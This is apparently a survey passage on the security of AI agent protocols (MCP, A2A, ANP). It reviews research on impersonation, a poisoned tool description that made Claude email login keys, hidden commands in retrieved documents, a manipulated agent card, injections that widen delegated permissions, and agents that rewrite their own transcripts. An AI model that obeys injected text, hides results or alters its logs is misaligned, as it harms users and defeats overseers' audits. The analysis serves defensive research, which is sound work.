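Lotfi and colleagues note that an A2A client can't verify what an opaque remote agent does with the data it receives, such as a passport number sent for a booking. A2A's designers made agents opaque so that companies could cooperate without exposing their software.

Cryptography can verify a small part of an agent's conduct. Budzyn and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing the data. The flight agent could prove that a fare is below the user's $500 limit without showing it. The receiver could check the proof in milliseconds, although producing it takes far more computing. But the proof would still be valid if the real fare were $420 and the flight agent entered $480. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that invented or malicious results pass the check as long as they fit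 the policy.

A client can check some results by asking a second agent. If two flight agents quote very different fares for the same seat, at least one is probably wrong. Asking a second agent doesn't protect confidential data, because sending a passport number to another company only gives that company a chance to misuse it too.

A hub helps detect misconduct mainly when one company runs both the hub and the agents. That company can monitor the machines the agents run on, for example with AgentSight, a tool described by Budzyn and colleagues. It records an agent's activity from the operating system's kernel and matches the model's responses to the actions they trigger. The operator of a hub that only relays messages between companies can't do this, so it learns little more about an agent's conduct than a peer would. The agent's own operator is in the best position to detect misconduct, but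 may also be responsible for it.

### Authority lent by someone else

Personal assistants already ask each other for private information. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) cites a user who told his assistant to get his sister's Netflix code from hers. Hylak would let his roommate's agent find out whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers require access to his list of orders, so an agent with permission to read the list could give either one. He concludes that models will have to learn social rules, because asking the user each time would produce so many requests that people would switch them off.

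This argument is weaker where software can tie an action to a particular person. Hylak also describes a flaw that let Meta's AI support assistant send a password reset for any account to whatever email address the requester supplied. By his reconstruction, the assistant's tool accepted both an account number and an address. If the tool had looked up the account itself, no wording could have redirected the reset. Engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them.

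Dividing authority among several agents can limit the harm. Hylak thinks this is probably safer than giving one assistant access to everything. For example, a therapy agent may need a lot of personal history, but it doesn't need to email the user's colleagues.

Moving authority to a hub makes misuse easier to detect, because one operator can compare all the requests, while each peer has to judge requests with less information. In both designs, someone still has to decide whether a permitted action serves the purpose for which the user gave permission.

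### The risks that Kong and colleagues call universal

Kong and colleagues list six risks that affect both client-server and peer-to-peer agents: impersonation, attacks through a compromised helper agent, "agent bullying", privacy leakage, evasion of responsibility, and denial of service.

An attacker can impersonate an agent by stealing or forging its credentials. Kong and colleagues expect authentication to work better in client-server designs, provided the server also verifies what agents can do. But that check addresses false claims about skills rather than false identities, and an authenticated agent can make such claims under either design.

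A compromised helper agent gives an attacker an indirect route to a better-protected agent. In one example, a weather agent behaves normally until it receives certain coordinates, then sends a false warning of heavy rain. A logistics agent trusts the forecast and cancels flights. The attacker doesn't have to break into the logistics company, and every message comes from the expected sender.

In bullying, a malicious agent repeatedly rejects or belittles another agent's output until the target changes its behaviour. For example, it might repeatedly tell a travel-planning agent that a competitor's plans are bad. The attack is most plausible against agents that learn from stored feedback. A hub could detect that one agent criticises everybody, while a peer would have access only to the criticism it receives. But persistence alone doesn't prove malice, because an honest reviewer may also reject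 the same faulty work ten times.

Private information can leak through deliberate theft, or through accidental disclosure by an agent with wide access to an agent with less. Kong and colleagues think that accidental disclosure may be harder to detect. Encryption doesn't prevent it, because the sender intends the recipient to read the message. If the travel agent forwards the whole conversation to a hotel, the hotel may learn about a medical appointment unrelated to the booking.

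Denial of service can also spread through ordinary conversation between agents. Kong and colleagues cite an attack called CORBA, in which harmless-looking instructions pass from agent to agent and keep consuming computing resources. The attack can spread through a network of any shape, so removing the hub doesn't prevent it.

### Five attacks on MCP and A2A

Kong and colleagues also carried out five attacks, four through MCP and one through A2A.

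| Attack | What the researchers did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code through MCP | Used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an official file server to change the computer's startup file | Anyone could open a command shell on the computer without logging in |
| Poisoned document through MCP | Hid a command in a document that Claude Opus 4 retrieved from a database | Claude ran the command |
| Poisoned tool description through MCP | Added an instruction to a file tool telling Claude Sonnet 4 to email the user's login keys | The researchers received the keys |
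| Altered tool code through MCP | Added a command that deleted a file, and told Claude not to list the remaining files | The file disappeared and Claude did not list the others |
| Manipulated agent card through A2A | Repeated "I provide the richest features" and asked the client to select this agent first | The client always chose the malicious agent |

The poisoned tool description shows the problem with language most clearly. The tool still worked normally, but text meant to explain it became an instruction that the model carried out with the user's access. The altered code is more ordinary malware, because the deletion would have happened regardless of how the model responded, and the attack relied on the model only to hide the result.

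Two of the user requests made the attacks easier. In the document test, the user told Claude to perform any actions it found. In the A2A test, the user asked for the "most feature-rich" agent, which matched the malicious card's wording. The A2A client had chosen each agent some of the time in 20 earlier attempts, so the new card did affect its choice. The MCP tests are single demonstrations using 2025 models, without success rates, so they don't show how often current models would fail.

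None of the five attacks tested a risk on the universal list. Kong and colleagues classify the MCP attacks as risks from tools, and the A2A attack as description poisoning, which they consider specific to client-server designs. But misleading agent cards also work without a central directory, so description poisoning belongs on the universal list at least as much as impersonation does.

### What stricter rules could fix

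A risk can appear in every current protocol either because they all lack the same rule or because agents have to use judgement, which no message format can replace. Stricter specifications would help much more with risks caused by a missing rule.

| Risk | What a specification could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Signed cards and authentication on both sides | Stolen keys |
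| Compromised helper | Approval of new versions and narrow permissions | False results within its normal task |
| Bullying | Authenticated feedback and a limit on repeated rejections | False criticism that looks honest |
| Privacy leakage | Labels that restrict who may receive certain data | Private facts in free text, or facts a reader can infer |
| Evasion of responsibility | Signed records of every handover | Faults inside an agent |
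| Denial of service | Deadlines, hop limits and budgets | Expensive tasks that look legitimate |

Better rules would nearly eliminate some flaws in A2A. For example, if every server checked who owned a conversation, a stranger could no longer add a task to it. Other weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues found include unverified notification addresses and results that arrive in pieces without adequate protection against tampering. Making A2A's optional safeguards mandatory would not be enough, because the researchers assumed the safeguards were already on.

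Lotfi and colleagues' method also favours problems that a specification can address, because they count something as a vulnerability only if they can name the mechanism A2A lacks. A misleading hotel review that leads a model to choose a bad room may break no security goal and involve no missing mechanism, so they would not count it.

The word "universal" therefore best describes prompt injection, accidental disclosure and bullying, which depend on how a model interprets language. It describes impersonation less well because protocols can require strong authentication in both designs, although neither design can prevent every key theft.

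### AgentRFC's six layers and eleven principles

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) divides an agent protocol into six layers and checks whether the specifications of several protocols fully cover each layer.

| Layer | MCP | A2A | ANP | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport security | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Message format | Gap | Complete | Too vague | Complete |
| Sessions and recovery | Gap | Gap | Too vague | Gap |
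| Identity and trust | Gap | Gap | Too vague | Gap |
| Meaning of actions, and consent | Gap | Gap | Too vague | Gap |
| Audit and accountability | Gap | Gap | Too vague | Gap |

Transport security is the only protection that is complete in all of the protocols, and they inherit it from HTTPS. It protects a message on its way to a payment agent, for example, but doesn't affect what the agent does after reading it.

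Zheng and Zhang defined eleven principles. Eight concern security: verifiable identity, authenticated lists of skills, delegation that never expands permissions, protected prompts, explicit consent, complete audit records, safe defaults, and credentials that expire with the session. The other three require well-formed messages, fully defined sessions, and security that holds when protocols are combined.

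To check the principles, the researchers turned the written rules into formal models. A program called TLC explored every state that a small system of two or three agents could reach and recorded the steps that led to each violation. The researchers covered five protocols, adding the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. Of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, 33 had violations. They also ran 42 tests on existing software and confirmed some of the violations there.

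The figure of 33 doesn't mean that the protocols broke 33 of their own rules. Zheng and Zhang sort their findings into four categories:

- The specification requires a protection, and the software fails to provide it.
- The specification only recommends the protection.
- The specification does not mention it, but the researchers' principles require it.
- An entire layer is too incomplete to define how the protocol should behave.

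Only two of the nine classified examples concern protections that a specification requires, and both are in MCP. One is a rule that servers must remove dangerous content from tool output, but MCP's reference software did not do this. A2A's lack of limits on delegation belongs in the third category because its specification does not require them.

A developer can fix software that ignores a rule, but if the rule is missing, the people who maintain the protocol have to decide what to do. Even MCP's sanitisation rule is difficult to apply, because no method reliably removes every harmful instruction from ordinary text while keeping all the useful ones.

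### Which ANP the researchers examined

Zheng and Zhang's March results for ANP, shown in the table above, are poor evidence about the Agent Network Protocol described earlier. The researchers expand the name as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", describe it as a protocol for negotiation among several parties, and cite only a white paper. They found its rules on identity vague, whereas the Agent Network Protocol has decentralised identifiers and encrypted messages. They may have modelled a different protocol, or an early account of the same one under the wrong name.

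In a follow-up study in June, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence by testing version 0.7.2 of the Agent Network Protocol software. It passed their checks on identity, message format and sessions, but failed on consent, audit records, safe defaults and credential revocation. A peer-to-peer identity system can therefore work well without determining what an identified agent is allowed to do.

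The June study found 35 problems in the specifications of five protocols. Another 10 checks passed, and 10 did not apply. The study's main table lists 12 of the problems as confirmed in software, but a separate summary of the tests lists more, including missing consent and audit controls in ANP, so the number confirmed is uncertain.

A pass can also mean less than it appears to. A2A passed the check on skill lists, but Lotfi and colleagues found that nobody verifies A2A agents' skills. Both results can be true if the check tested only whether an agent can sign its list.

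### How an injection can widen a delegation

When agents use several protocols together, the combination can create problems that no single protocol has. Suppose the user allows the flight agent to book a ticket for up to $500, but not to request refunds.

1. The flight agent uses an MCP tool to read a notice about the flight. An attacker has added a sentence telling agents to let the payment agent issue refunds too.
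2. The tool returns the notice as a normal result, and the flight agent's model treats the sentence as an instruction.
3. The flight agent delegates the payment through A2A and includes permission for refunds.
4. The payment agent receives a properly formatted request from an authenticated sender. A2A has no rule that makes it check whether the flight agent ever had permission for refunds.

The MCP log would contain an ordinary tool call, and the A2A log would contain an ordinary delegation. Someone would have to connect the two entries to discover that a sentence in a notice had widened the permission.

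Zheng and Zhang modelled this kind of attack in *AgentRFC*, and 20 of 21 checks failed across five protocol combinations. The June study expanded this to eight combinations, and 30 of 43 checks failed, including seven of nine for MCP with A2A.

These results prove that the modelled rules allow the attack, but not that it would work on a particular payment agent. A bank could still refuse the refund, because A2A leaves issuing access tokens to outside services. In the June study, the tests of combined protocols on real software covered two MCP servers in a chain and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, but the attack from MCP to A2A was shown only in the formal model. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) also distinguishes this formal analysis from its own experiment on live models.

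An attack using two MCP servers shows that the general pattern is realistic. Zheng and colleagues describe how Snyk Labs, a security research group, used one server to fetch a web page with hidden instructions. The agent then used the second server to read a private file and the first to send its contents to the attacker. Both servers worked as intended. The failure was in the agent that connected them, which chose the file to open based on text from a web page.

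Older protocols can often prevent attacks of this kind by making their messages distinguishable. *Trust a Few* (2026) analyses two protocols that use signed messages. When the messages had no labels identifying their protocol, an attacker could pass off a message from one as a message from the other. Distinct labels or separate keys prevented these attacks. MCP and A2A already use different message formats, but that doesn't help when a model reads text from an MCP tool and writes a new, correctly formatted A2A message based on it.

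A rule that delegated rights can never widen would stop the refund in the example, if the payment agent enforced it. It wouldn't stop an injection from getting the flight agent to add $80 of unwanted insurance to a $420 ticket, because the agent is allowed to spend up to $500.

The same gap exists in the other direction when a travel agent delegates a task with a strict limit to a flight agent, which then calls an MCP tool without passing on the limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that the limits of an A2A delegation also apply to the tools the receiving agent uses.

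In Zheng and colleagues' model, the connection has a list of permitted actions, such as reading a file or using the network. The Snyk attack required the agent to have permission for both. If its operator had allowed only one during the task, the attacker could not have received the file.

A central gateway for A2A would not receive the MCP notice that started the attack. A gateway that handled both kinds of traffic could connect the two, but the airline would have to run it or give its operator access to the agent's tools. A peer-to-peer design has the same problem. The June study found failures in three of four checks whether MCP was paired with ANP or with A2A. Knowing that a message came from the airline's agent is not enough to tell whether a stranger's text influenced it.

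### No common duty to keep records

Zheng and Zhang found that none of the protocols requires a complete audit trail, and the June study found the same gap in all five it examined. According to *MCP-38* (2026), if an MCP operator doesn't add its own logging, an attacker can use an agent to steal data without leaving recoverable evidence in a log. Without that logging, the operator may also be unable to prove who connected to which server and when.

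Companies can still keep their own logs, but the airline's may have no identifier that links a booking to the tools used for it.

Adding an identifier for audits can be difficult once an agent's tools are built. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an MCP system in finance whose tools had no place for a case number or session details. The developers had to change the interface of every tool so that investigators could connect its actions to a case. The paper concludes that designers need to plan for audits before they build the tools.

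*SMCP* (2026) proposes a secure version of MCP that would require a structured record of each login, policy decision, tool call and response. Each record could include the user and the chain of agents that delegated the task. An investigator could then trace the refund request in the example from the payment agent back to the MCP notice, if the airline shared its records.

A hub's operator can require every message to have a case number. Independent companies have to agree on the number and its format, so a requirement in the protocol would help them more than it would help the operator.

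The specification would also have to define who writes the record. *Ring-0 by Default* examined three command-line agents that store transcripts in files their own tools can modify. Two rewrote their transcripts when running in a bypass mode. When the researchers inserted a forged entry, all three loaded it as a user message after a restart. These transcripts would have satisfied a rule that only required agents to keep a log.
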